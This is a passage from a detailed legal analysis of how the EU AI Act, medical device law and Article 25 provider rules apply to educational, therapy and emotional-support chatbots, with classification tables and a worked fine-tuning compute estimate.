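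The human's role can matter when a provider decides whether its chatbot qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption, a decision that no authority approves in advance. The order in which the teacher and the chatbot work is important. If the teacher marks the essays first and the chatbot then checks the written comments for contradictions, the chatbot may only be improving completed work. If the chatbot marks first and the teacher approves the results, the chatbot has evaluated each student, and the Commission will not accept that as preparation.

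High-risk systems need human control. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* concludes that the Act rules out fully automated grading of high-stakes exams without meaningful human control. CoTutor's developers require educators to approve consequential decisions and to give reasons when they override the system.

The table applies the draft guidelines to ten uses, assuming in each case that the provider offers the chatbot for that use and no other listed use.

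| Use of the chatbot | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering applicants' questions about entry requirements | Not high-risk | It gives general information and does not influence admission decisions |
| Recommending which applicants to admit | High-risk | It assists with admission decisions under point 3(a) |
| Commenting on a draft essay before the pupil submits it | Not high-risk | The feedback is formative |
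| Proposing marks for coursework that counts | High-risk | The assessment is summative, even if a teacher approves every mark |
| Choosing a pupil's next algebra exercise from past mistakes | Not high-risk, but disputed | The draft excludes adaptive tutoring, while point 3(b) mentions steering the learning process |
| Writing unit reports for the teacher to use in final grades | High-risk | The reports contribute to a summative assessment |
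| Recommending a language class for a new student to the school | High-risk | It assesses the student's level under point 3(c) |
| Watching for cheating during an online exam | High-risk | It monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour under point 3(d) |
| Checking homework for plagiarism | Not high-risk under point 3(d) | Pupils do the work outside a supervised test |
| Checking a teacher's finished exam paper for unclear wording | Exempt under Article 6(3) | It improves completed human work without changing the substance |

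## Which uses of a chatbot in therapy and emotional support are high-risk

Annex III lists education as a high-risk area, but not therapy, so a chatbot is not high-risk merely because it listens to a grieving widower or suggests breathing exercises. It is high-risk only if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess, it triages emergencies, it helps a public authority decide who is eligible for care, or it infers emotions from biometric data such as a person's voice.

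The Commission says in paragraph 173 of its draft guidelines that language-based AI companions are "not specifically classified as high-risk", which confirms what BEUC and other critics say about the list. The Commission adds that a companion may still be high-risk if its maker intends it to read emotions from voice or video calls. A companion can also be high-risk by meeting any of the other three tests.

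A support chatbot can also fall under an entry unrelated to emotional support. If an employer's wellbeing chatbot also rates staff for promotion, the entry on employment applies because of those ratings.

### What makes a support chatbot a medical device

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. Under Article 2(1), medical purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting, treating and alleviating disease. Treating depression is a medical purpose, while keeping someone company is not. Many conversations with chatbots, such as a nightly talk about not sleeping, could be either treatment or company.

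Under the Medical Device Regulation, as under the AI Act, the maker's instructions and sales materials are evidence of a product's intended purpose. Recital 19 adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in healthcare, and neither is software for lifestyle and wellbeing. A general-purpose chatbot therefore does not become a medical device when a therapist uses it to draft letters or a patient tells it about a panic attack.

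The recital gives companies a reason to label their apps as wellbeing products. An app marketed as offering "a calmer mind in ten minutes a day" is a wellbeing product, but the same app probably has a medical purpose if the company claims on its website that it reduces the symptoms of depression. Researchers tested Therabot as a treatment for people with depression and anxiety, so a company that used that trial to market it could not plausibly call it a wellbeing product.

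In *Brain Products* (2012), the Court of Justice held that equipment for recording brain activity is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A competitor had wanted to stop a company from selling such equipment without certification as a medical device, but the company said the equipment was not for medical use. The case concerned an older directive, but the definition still depends on the maker's intention, so an app honestly labelled as a wellness product would probably not be a medical device even if some users treated it as their therapist.

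Phrases such as "support for people living with anxiety" are harder to judge, because they refer to a condition but not to treatment. An authority would probably look at the rest of the product. A programme of weekly exercises with a symptom score at the end looks much more like treatment than a diary does.

A safety feature can also suggest a medical purpose. A companion app that shows a helpline number when someone mentions suicide only gives information. If its maker advertises that the app analyses weeks of messages to predict which users will become suicidal, the app is much closer to medical monitoring and prediction. Makers who want to avoid medical device law may therefore choose a cruder safeguard, which is a bad incentive for products that people turn to in a crisis.

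Some scholars would give the label less weight. Stephen Gilbert, who studies device regulation at Dresden University of Technology, argued with colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that chatbots built on large language models need approval as medical devices. In 2025 he and other co-authors made a similar case about chatbots that imitate therapy. The argument is most convincing for a character that a platform presents as a psychologist, because the character's name and description are evidence of its purpose. It is less convincing for a general assistant that can hold the same conversation if asked, because device law does not classify software by everything it can do.

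The Commission does not say in the draft whether emotional-support chatbots are medical devices. It says that systems for triaging emergency patients can be devices, and that its examples of non-device triage systems do no clinical assessment or diagnosis. This suggests that a chatbot is likely to fall under medical device law if it assesses a patient's condition rather than only talking with the patient.

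### When a device needs a notified body

A therapy chatbot can be a medical device without being high-risk under the AI Act, because Article 6(1) covers only products that an outside body must assess. Whether a medical device needs this assessment depends on its class. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* explains that medical devices fall into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, according to their purpose and risks. Makers of class I software normally assess it themselves, but software in the three higher classes needs assessment by an outside body, called a notified body.

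Rule 11 of the Medical Devices Regulation puts software in class IIa if it provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa or higher. All other software is in class I.

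A chatbot that scores a patient's answers for a psychiatrist clearly informs a decision. This is less clear for a chatbot that leads the patient through an exercise for challenging anxious thoughts. Its maker could argue that it belongs in class I because the exercise is the treatment and nobody uses the output to decide anything.

That argument will be hard to win. Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, considers that almost any software for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment also provides information for such decisions. It quotes EK-Med, a German forum for notified bodies, which expected the rule to push apps in particular into higher classes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) likewise reports that most medical software, including most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions, has ended up in class IIa.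 These sources describe general practice, not rulings on therapy chatbots, but they make class IIa the safer assumption for a chatbot that treats a mental illness.

A chatbot for severely depressed patients could belong in a higher class, because a wrong decision about whether someone needs urgent help could lead to a death. The class affects how closely the notified body examines the device, but not whether the AI Act treats it as high-risk, because classes IIa, IIb and III all meet the Act's condition of outside assessment.

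Chatbots that hospitals build themselves are a less obvious case. Device law lets health institutions make and use some devices in-house without the usual certification, so one could argue that an in-house therapy chatbot needs no outside assessment and is not high-risk by this route. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, the Commission has proposed letting hospitals pass such devices to other, legally independent institutions if doing so serves public health. More patients could then use a chatbot that no notified body had examined.

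Article 6(1) can also apply to emotional-support chatbots through toy-safety law. A talking bear that comforts a child could be high-risk even if it is not a medical device, provided that the toy requires outside assessment and its chatbot is a safety component. The European Commission says that an AI system which recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component, since its failure would not endanger anyone. It would be harder to say that no one would be endangered by the failure of a chatbot that responds to a frightened child.

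### What the reform of device law would change

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of medical device law. It would rewrite Rule 11, which could take some therapy chatbots out of the high-risk category. It would also move medical devices to another part of Annex I of the AI Act, which would remove most of the Act's duties for therapy chatbots that stay high-risk.

Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* explains that software would start in class I under the proposed Rule 11. It would move to a higher class only if it "informs or drives" a patient's care in a serious or critical situation. A chatbot for mild insomnia might then not need assessment by a notified body, but one that helps decide how to treat suicidal patients still would.

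Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Gleiss Lutz calls the default a fundamental change but warns that other parts of the rule might still put software in class IIa merely because people use it in "non-serious situations". Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would remain in class IIa or higher. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, from the industry association COCIR, objects that the terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation.

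Commission official Alkhayat told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the aim was to match the class of software more closely to its clinical risk. This would be difficult for a therapy chatbot, because depression can go from mild to life-threatening within months. A maker might say that its app is only for mild symptoms, but the app would have to recognise when a user's symptoms were no longer mild, which is itself a clinical judgement.

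Medical devices are listed in Section A of Annex I, so their makers must meet all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission explains that only Article 6(1) and a few other provisions apply to products in Section B. If devices were moved there, a therapy chatbot could still be classed as high-risk, but its maker would follow device law almost exclusively. Gleiss Lutz notes that the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing more detailed device rules, so some of those requirements could still apply through device law.

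The European Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B, according to Medical Device Network (2026). The Council wanted to keep devices under both sets of rules, and MedTech Europe, an association of device makers, reports that the Council's position prevailed. Under the deal of 7 May, devices stayed in Section A, but the Commission gained the power to limit the AI Act's application where device law offers equivalent protection. The law firm Cooley confirms that the final Digital Omnibus moved only machinery to Section B.

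This did not settle the matter, because the reform of device law is still under negotiation. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects those negotiations to become the main forum for deciding how the two laws fit together. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, reports in *Medizinprodukte* that the Council adopted its own negotiating position on 8 December 2026. The association warned that the Council's text would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI.

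The device industry's main argument for taking medical devices out of the AI Act is that the Act duplicates existing requirements. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, so the association sees no benefit to patients in a separate procedure for the AI. In September, TÜV-Verband had already opposed the change in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Both associations have a commercial interest, since device makers pay for tests and testing organisations sell them.

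The argument about duplication is reasonable for a therapy chatbot that a notified body examines thoroughly. It is weaker for one that drops to class I under the new Rule 11, because no notified body would examine it and its maker would not face the AI Act's high-risk duties by this route. For therapy chatbots, the wording of Rule 11 may therefore matter more than the better-known dispute over Annex I.

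### Triage in a mental-health crisis

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set dispatch priorities, or triage emergency patients. The Commission relies on EU telecoms law to define an emergency call, and that definition includes text messages and video. Someone can therefore make an emergency call by typing into a chat window.

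One of the draft's examples is a mental-health crisis chatbot that assesses the severity and urgency of messages sent to an emergency mental-health service, without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis. The Commission treats it as high-risk because it carries out the first triage, directs the service's response and may misclassify people. Someone in immediate danger could wait for hours if the chatbot classified their message as routine.

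In the Commission's view, the lack of a clinical assessment helps to show that the chatbot is not a medical device, but does not make it less risky. If the chatbot did assess patients clinically, it could be a medical device and become high-risk under Article 6(1). Under paragraph 331, point 5(d) still applies to a triage system if Article 6(1) does not. A crisis chatbot should therefore stay high-risk even if the reform moved it to class I.

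Leaving the final decision to a person does not take a triage system off the high-risk list either. In another of the draft's examples, a system listens to waiting emergency calls and alerts staff to any that seem life-threatening. A person decides which call to take first, but the system is still high-risk because it has already classified the calls.

A tool that transcribes an unclear emergency call and picks out relevant keywords falls outside point 5(d) because it does not evaluate the call. However, the Commission includes an assistant that detects keywords that may indicate a medical emergency and helps classify the call. A chatbot that highlights "pills" in a message is probably outside point 5(d) if the highlight only makes the text easier to read, but inside if it marks the message as urgent for staff.

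If the clinic that sorts overnight messages from people in distress runs a crisis service, its chatbot matches the Commission's example. If the clinic is an ordinary practice and its chatbot only arranges appointments, the entry does not cover the chatbot, because the Commission excludes appointment scheduling as unrelated to life-threatening emergencies.

Many clinics are somewhere in between. A practice may tell patients to ring 112 in an emergency, know that some will write to it instead, and buy a chatbot that moves the most worrying messages to the top of its inbox. The chatbot's maker could argue that the practice is not an emergency service. An authority could reply that a product sold for finding suicidal patients in an inbox is sold for emergency triage, whatever kind of clinic buys it. The authority's argument fits the purpose of the entry better, but the Commission's example refers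 specifically to "emergency mental health services", so the final guidelines should settle the question.

Paragraph 330 of the draft also needs clearer wording, because it refers to systems that "dispatch" triage systems, which makes no sense. The examples show that the Commission means systems that decide which patients come first, and makers should read the paragraph that way for now.

A companion app that responds to talk of suicide with a helpline number is not doing triage in this sense, because it does not rank people for an emergency service. An app that decides for itself when to alert an ambulance service could be high-risk. The Commission lists chatbots that trigger emergency medical services inside medical institutions as high-risk, and the entry covers dispatching such services in any setting.

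### Deciding who gets publicly funded care

Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. If a public health service can pay for only a limited number of therapy sessions, a chatbot that interviews applicants and recommends who should receive therapy is high-risk, even if an official approves each recommendation.

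The same interview on a private therapy platform would fall outside point 5(a) if the platform only decided which paying customers to accept. But point 5(a) still applies if a private company makes the decision for a public authority. The Commission also counts private bodies as public authorities if they provide services of public interest and have special legal powers.

A system that decides who gets care first can be high-risk, as can one that refuses care. The Commission gives the example of a system that divides scarce hours of home care among people who are all entitled to some. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that decides which eligible patients start therapy now and which wait would be high-risk if a public authority used it.

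The draft's two examples of chatbots that assist a case handler, an official who decides on applications, show how much the content of an answer matters. One chatbot answers legal questions about an individual's application for care benefits. The Commission treats it as high-risk because its case-specific answers materially influence the decision, even though the official remains responsible.

The other chatbot answers factual questions, such as how old the applicant is. It also falls under point 5(a), because the decision depends on its answers. But it qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption because it only retrieves existing information, which the official has to review before deciding.

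A general-purpose chatbot can easily retrieve facts and evaluate eligibility in the same conversation. An official might ask it for the date of an applicant's last hospital stay, then ask whether the stay meets the conditions for funded therapy, which requires evaluating eligibility. A maker that wants the exemption would have to limit the product to retrieving facts and consistently describe it that way.

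Systems that write summaries are harder to classify. The Commission exempts from the high-risk category a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler who also reviews the relevant information. But a summary of a psychiatric history that omits a suicide attempt could change the decision even if it contains no recommendation, so the exemption is reasonable only if the case handler actually checks the reports.

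A system that identifies people who need preventive care is outside point 5(a) if nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. It is high-risk if it also checks whether they are eligible before inviting them. A public health service's chatbot could therefore tell people about local support groups without falling under point 5(a), but it would be more likely to be high-risk if it told some of them that they did not qualify.

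### Reading emotions from voice, face or typing

Point 1(c) covers emotion recognition, which the Act defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice. A chatbot that infers sadness from the words "I can't stop crying" uses only the meaning of the text, so it falls outside this entry.

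The speed and rhythm of someone's typing can be biometric data, although the text they type is not. The Commission lists keystroke analysis among the behavioural characteristics that systems may use to categorise people. A journalling app that inferred a user's mood from how they typed could therefore fall under point 1(c), even without using a microphone or camera.

Voice is the more common case. The Commission's examples of emotion recognition include call-centre software that infers anger or happiness from a customer's tone, pitch and volume. They also include a smartwatch that uses voice and heart rate to track its wearer's mood and suggest ways to feel better, even though only the wearer sees the results. A companion app that tracks a user's mood from their voice during a phone call would be high-risk, even if it is not a medical device.

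Detecting that a person is whispering is not emotion recognition unless the system also infers an emotion from the whisper, such as fear. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions, so a sleep-coaching chatbot could listen for signs of fatigue without performing emotion recognition. The Commission makes clear that a maker cannot avoid the entry on emotion recognition by calling anger an "attitude".

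This distinction is hard to apply to chatbots that process sound directly instead of turning speech into text first. Such a chatbot may answer more gently when a user's voice trembles, even though nobody programmed a step that labels the user as sad. Emotion recognition is part of the chatbot's purpose if its maker advertises that it can hear how people feel, but a maker that promises only natural conversation could argue that the gentler reply is a by-product. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, a company that sells a general-purpose voice assistant would be safer if it also ruled out emotion recognition in its materials.

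Paragraph 173 of the draft cites the wrong point, which could confuse companion makers. It refers to companions that read emotions as high-risk under point 1(b), which covers sorting people by sensitive characteristics. Emotion recognition is covered by point 1(c), and the paragraph appears in the discussion of that point.

### A counselling chatbot in a school

Suppose a secondary school offers its pupils a chatbot for talking about exam stress, friendships and trouble at home. If the chatbot only replies to pupils' messages and suggests seeing the school counsellor when a problem sounds serious, it is not high-risk. It does not evaluate learning, treat an illness, triage emergencies or use biometric data, and the Act's education entries do not cover pastoral care.

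The school then asks for a version that shows the counsellor which pupils to see first. A list of pupils who would like to talk is not emergency triage, and a school counsellor is not normally an emergency service. The product could count as emergency triage if its maker sold it for detecting suicidal pupils and referring them to a crisis team. If the school also used the chatbot's reports to decide which class a pupil may join, the education entry on assessing a person's level might apply.

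A chatbot that analyses pupils' voices to measure their anxiety would generally be illegal in school. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, so schools cannot wait for the high-risk rules to start before complying. In an app for adults at home, the same feature would be high-risk but not banned.

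The ban's wording does not mention biometric data, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices limit the ban to emotion recognition as the Act defines it. That definition requires biometric data, so text-only chatbots fall outside the ban. This reading is probably right, because the definition would otherwise have little effect, but a court could take the wording more literally. A school that buys a text-only chatbot could reduce this risk by choosing one that does not produce mood scores.

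The Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which is the maker's declaration that the device meets EU requirements. General monitoring of wellbeing does not qualify. Labelling a voice-based support app as a wellness product can therefore keep it out of device law at home, but at school it means the app does not qualify for the medical exception and stays under the ban.

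A school might instead rely on the safety exception if a pupil's voice could reveal that their life was in danger. This argument is more plausible for a chatbot that pupils contact in a crisis than for one that listens to every pupil each Monday to gauge the year group's mood.

Even if an exception to the ban applies, the chatbot is still high-risk under point 1(c), whatever its class under device law, because it recognises emotions from biometric data. The ban also covers workplaces, so a voice-based version for stressed teachers would face the same restrictions.

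### Classifying a support chatbot step by step

A maker can apply the rules by asking these questions in order, starting with whether the product is banned, because testing cannot make a banned product legal.

1. Will people use the chatbot at school or at work, and does it infer emotions from voice, face or typing? If so, the Act bans it unless it serves a medical or safety purpose.
2. Does the maker intend it to diagnose, treat or monitor an illness, and does its device class require a notified body?
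3. Does it sort people by urgency for emergency care, or dispatch emergency help?
4. Does a public authority, or someone acting for one, use it to decide who can have care or how soon?
5. Does it infer emotions from biometric data in any other setting, or under an exception to the ban?

The chatbot is high-risk if the answer to any of questions 2 to 5 is yes, although the Article 6(3) exemption may apply to questions 3 to 5. The results below assume that the maker sells each product for the use described and no other listed use.

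| Product | Question that decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A general text assistant whose maker consistently excludes the listed uses and makes no medical claims | None | Not high-risk, even if many users confide in it |
| An app that offers therapy sessions to treat moderate depression | 2 | High-risk as a device in class IIa or higher, but the new Rule 11 could change its class |
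| A chatbot that ranks messages to a mental-health crisis service by urgency | 3 | High-risk under point 5(d), even without a clinical assessment |
| A public health service's chatbot that recommends who receives funded therapy | 4 | High-risk under point 5(a), even if an official decides |
| A school wellbeing chatbot that judges pupils' moods from their voices | 1 | Banned; if a medical or safety exception applied, high-risk under point 1(c) |

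## When a school, clinic or app maker becomes the provider

The classifications so far are for chatbots whose makers sell them for the use in question. But a teacher may mark essays with a chatbot sold for office work, or a clinic may write its own instructions for one and let patients talk to it. Article 25 of the AI Act sets out when someone other than the original maker takes on the provider's duties, such as testing and documenting the system.

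Many app makers, such as a start-up that sells a therapy app built on a licensed model, are providers even without Article 25. The article matters more for schools and clinics that take a finished product and do something new with it.

Some cases could be classified in two ways. In his paper for CERRE, Schnurr describes a company that sends CVs to a general-purpose chatbot through a programming interface and gets back a ranked shortlist. He treats the company as having changed the chatbot's purpose under Article 25, although one could also say it has built its own recruitment tool. The company is the provider either way, but the classification affects what help it can demand from the chatbot's maker.

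### The three triggers in Article 25(1)

Under Article 25(1)(a), anyone who puts their name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider. A school that buys a marking tool and offers it to staff as "Northgate Marker" would have a provider's duties even if it changed nothing else. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, justifies this rule by the trust people place in a brand. The school can avoid this result if its contract leaves the duties with the seller, which Article 25 expressly allows.

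Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk afterwards. A change is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to screen applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to assess current staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification. He is less sure about smaller changes, such as using the system for every job the retailer advertises, or using the seller's settings to lower the shortlist cut-off. A school would face the same doubt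 if it bought a tool for marking English essays and then used it for history, or set it to give more weight to grammar.

Changes that the original provider planned and assessed in advance do not make a school the new provider, so the original provider has some control over how far schools can adapt the tool. A provider that covers all the humanities in its assessment leaves schools more freedom than one that covers only English. Small changes can also add up. A school might adjust the marking instructions every term until the tool works quite differently from the one the provider tested. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the Commission body drafting guidance on these rules, could consider a periodic check for this, though he warns that it would add to the compliance burden.

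The most important trigger for chatbots is Article 25(1)(c). It applies when someone changes the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The other two triggers apply only to systems that are already high-risk.

Which trigger is relevant to a school therefore depends on which view of purpose is right. On the declared-purpose view, a school that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a marking tool falls under (c). Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, the chatbot may already be high-risk, in which case the relevant triggers are (a) and (b).

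A school that put its crest on such a chatbot and used it only for newsletters could become the provider of a high-risk system, while a neighbouring school that used the same chatbot under its original name to mark final essays would remain a deployer. The Commission can hardly want this result, and the contract exception could prevent it, but a company that does not think its chatbot is high-risk is unlikely to have written a clause accepting the provider's duties.

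Trigger (b) would be hard to apply to such a chatbot. A substantial modification is defined by comparison with the system in the original conformity assessment, and as Schnurr notes, general-purpose systems generally have no such assessment. An authority would therefore have nothing to compare the school's version with.

### What the original provider still owes

Under Article 25(2), when someone else becomes the provider, the original provider stops being one, but only for "that specific AI system". If a school turned ChatGPT into a marking tool, OpenAI would no longer be the provider of the school's version but would still be the provider of ChatGPT for everyone else.

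This division works better for software that a customer installs and controls than for a chatbot on the maker's own servers, because the maker can replace the chatbot's underlying model overnight. Schnurr describes a similar problem with the retailer's hiring system, whose accuracy changes significantly when the seller switches to a newer model. A school would have to notice the switch and check whether the chatbot still marked essays the same way. Unless its contract required the maker to give notice, the school might learn of the change only when the marks looked wrong.

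The chatbot's maker may be just as poorly informed. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a school to tell the maker that it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The maker could therefore owe the school technical documentation and access for testing without knowing it.

The maker does not have to give this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Schnurr wants guidance on what form the statement must take, where it must appear, and whether the maker must also add technical safeguards. Almost every company will include the statement if one sentence in the terms of service is enough. Fewer companies may use the exception if the chatbot must also refuse to grade, and that refusal would protect pupils better than the sentence would.

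Paragraph 12 also seems to set a higher standard than Article 25(2), because it requires consistent limits, while Article 25(2) requires only a clear statement. A company with a clear ban in its terms but a vague home page might meet Article 25(2) and still fall short of paragraph 12. A school that used the chatbot for marking could then argue under paragraph 12 that the company was the provider all along. If the school lost that argument, it would be the provider itself and would have no right to the company's help under Article 25(2).

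Article 25(3) applies to high-risk AI that is a safety component of a product covered by Section A of Annex I, such as a toy. If the manufacturer sells the AI with the product under its own name, the manufacturer is the provider of the AI. The maker of a talking bear could therefore be responsible for the chatbot inside it even if another company developed the chatbot.

Article 25(4) requires written agreements with suppliers even when no one has changed a system's purpose, so these agreements are the main source of help for a start-up that builds a high-risk therapy app on a licensed model. However, a start-up has little power to negotiate with a large AI company. The AI Office may publish free template terms for some of these agreements, which would give small firms a starting point, but using them would be voluntary.

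The help Schnurr's recruitment company can get from the chatbot's maker depends on which of the two explanations applies. If the company changed the chatbot's purpose, it has a right to help under paragraph 2, unless the maker has opted out. If it built its own tool, the help depends on what it can negotiate into the agreement under paragraph 4, which has no opt-out.

### Which acts change a chatbot's purpose

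Suppose a chatbot's maker has so consistently ruled out using it for marking that the chatbot is not high-risk on either view. A history teacher pastes one final essay into it and asks for a mark out of 20.

On Hacker and Holweg's reading, this probably makes the school a provider. In their example, a personnel department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few job candidates, and the company "immediately becomes a provider of a high-risk AI system", even though staff check the result by hand and use no other AI in recruitment. Hacker and Holweg consider the rule clear and easy to follow, provided that everyone who works with AI knows which areas are high-risk.

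Schnurr is more hesitant, though his examples are also further from the final decision. In one, a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. Personnel staff still rank the candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this changes the assistant's purpose. He is equally unsure about lecturers who write exam questions with a chatbot.

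The strict reading has some support in the text. Article 25(1) names deployers among those who can become providers, so an organisation can become one without reselling a system. The strict reading also protects people better, at least on paper, since a bad mark that makes a pupil fail does the same harm even if the teacher used the chatbot only once.

But it is hard to describe typing a single prompt as modifying a chatbot's "intended purpose". That purpose depends on the provider's materials, which a teacher doesn't change by typing a question. If every unintended use changed the purpose, it would also be hard to distinguish a new purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

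The strict reading is also impractical. A provider has to assess a system before putting it into service, and a school cannot do that each time a teacher writes a new prompt. The better reading is probably that the purpose changes when an organisation makes marking students' work an established use of the chatbot. Schools don't produce sales material for the chatbot, so the evidence would have to come from what a school tells its staff and how it sets up the software.

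A written policy would be the clearest evidence that a school has given the chatbot a new purpose. If a head teacher instructs the history department to mark final coursework with it, the school has given it a new purpose even though nobody has changed the software. Schnurr likewise argues that the legal trigger for his recruitment tool is the new purpose, not a technical change.

Suppose instead that a school forbids marking with the chatbot and a teacher does it anyway. It would be harsh to hold that the school had changed the chatbot's purpose. It would be even harsher to treat the teacher as the provider, though an authority could in theory do so because Article 25 refers to "any" deployer or other third party.

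Most schools will be in between, with no policy and several teachers who mark with the chatbot while the head teacher ignores the practice. Schnurr asks the AI Office to address cases like this, where staff gradually come to use a system for high-risk purposes in their everyday work. Under the established-use test, a school that knew about the marking and let it continue would find it hard to deny responsibility.

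**Saved instructions.** Many chatbots let a customer save a system prompt, a set of instructions that the chatbot follows in every conversation. The instructions that made GPT-4 give hints in the Turkish trial would probably not change a chatbot's legal purpose, because the Commission's draft does not treat maths practice as a listed use. An instruction to give each final essay a mark out of 20 would change that purpose, and the school would struggle to claim it did so by accident, since someone had to write the instruction and share it with colleagues.

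Hacker and Holweg reach a similar conclusion about custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and documents. They think someone who makes a custom GPT for evaluating CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), though probably not the provider of a model.

A school might also connect the chatbot to a folder with its marking scheme and past papers, so that it looks up relevant passages before answering. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, does not change the model itself. Its legal effect depends on what the school uses it for. Applying a marking scheme to final coursework is a high-risk use, but looking up the date of sports day is not.

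Retrieval also creates a risk that only the school can control. Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance assistant that relies on an outdated manual and endangers workers. A chatbot that retrieves last year's marking scheme could similarly give wrong marks, and a test that compared its marks with that scheme would not reveal the error. This is a good reason to give the school some responsibility, whoever the provider is.

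A school could also fine-tune the model by training it on additional examples, such as essays that teachers have already marked. Whether the chatbot becomes high-risk still depends on its purpose. It would become high-risk if it were fine-tuned to award final marks, but not if it were fine-tuned to write newsletters in the school's style.

**A new name.** Renaming a chatbot that is not high-risk does not change its purpose. But a company that sells it under a new name will usually write new instructions and advertisements, which can change its purpose. If an app maker renames a general assistant "ExamMarker", the name alone is strong evidence of a new purpose, unlike a name such as "Anna" that a clinic might give its assistant.

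The exemption in Article 6(3) limits all of these results, because Article 25(1)(c) applies only if the changed system is still high-risk under Article 6 once the exemption is taken into account. A university whose lecturers draft exam questions with a chatbot and grade by hand could argue that the chatbot does only preparatory work. If that is right, the university does not become the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker may not know about the exam questions, so nobody would clearly be responsible for the documentation and registration that the exemption requires.

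The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain the three triggers in more detail. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists these guidelines and another set on substantial modification. Neither set was among the developments Uuk reported on 24 November, so schools still have no official answer about the single prompt.

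### Becoming the provider of a model

Someone who changes a general-purpose model enough by fine-tuning it can become the provider of the modified model, with the separate duties that apply to models. This applies whether or not anyone uses the model for marking or therapy, though people often confuse it with becoming the provider of a high-risk system.

The European Commission (2025) addressed this in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. As the news site PYMNTS reports, most of those who modify a model do not become providers, because that requires significantly changing how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

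A school will rarely know that figure, because many AI companies do not publish it. When the figure is unknown, according to LexBlog, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

A worked example shows how far a school is from either threshold. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Suppose that a school fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 marked essays of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through the essays three times. The model then processes 30 million tokens:

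6 × 100 billion × 30 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 185,000 times the school's computation. The lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is roughly 1,850 times the school's computation. A ministry that used a million essays would need 100 times as much computation as the school and would still be well below both thresholds.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, and that the assessment is made case by case. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (Clifford Chance, 2025) describes the threshold as indicative and open to revision as technology and markets change. A school that fine-tunes a chatbot can therefore be fairly confident that it does not become a model provider.

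Hacker and Holweg, writing about the threshold the AI Office first proposed, think that computing power is not enough on its own. Even a little fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unexpected ways, and changes such as a new system prompt may involve no training. One of their scenarios is a chatbot that gives harmful or suicidal advice because its developers left out psychological warning signs when they trained it on human feedback. They would keep the threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong. If the scan revealed major new risks, the modifier would become a model provider however little computing power it had used.

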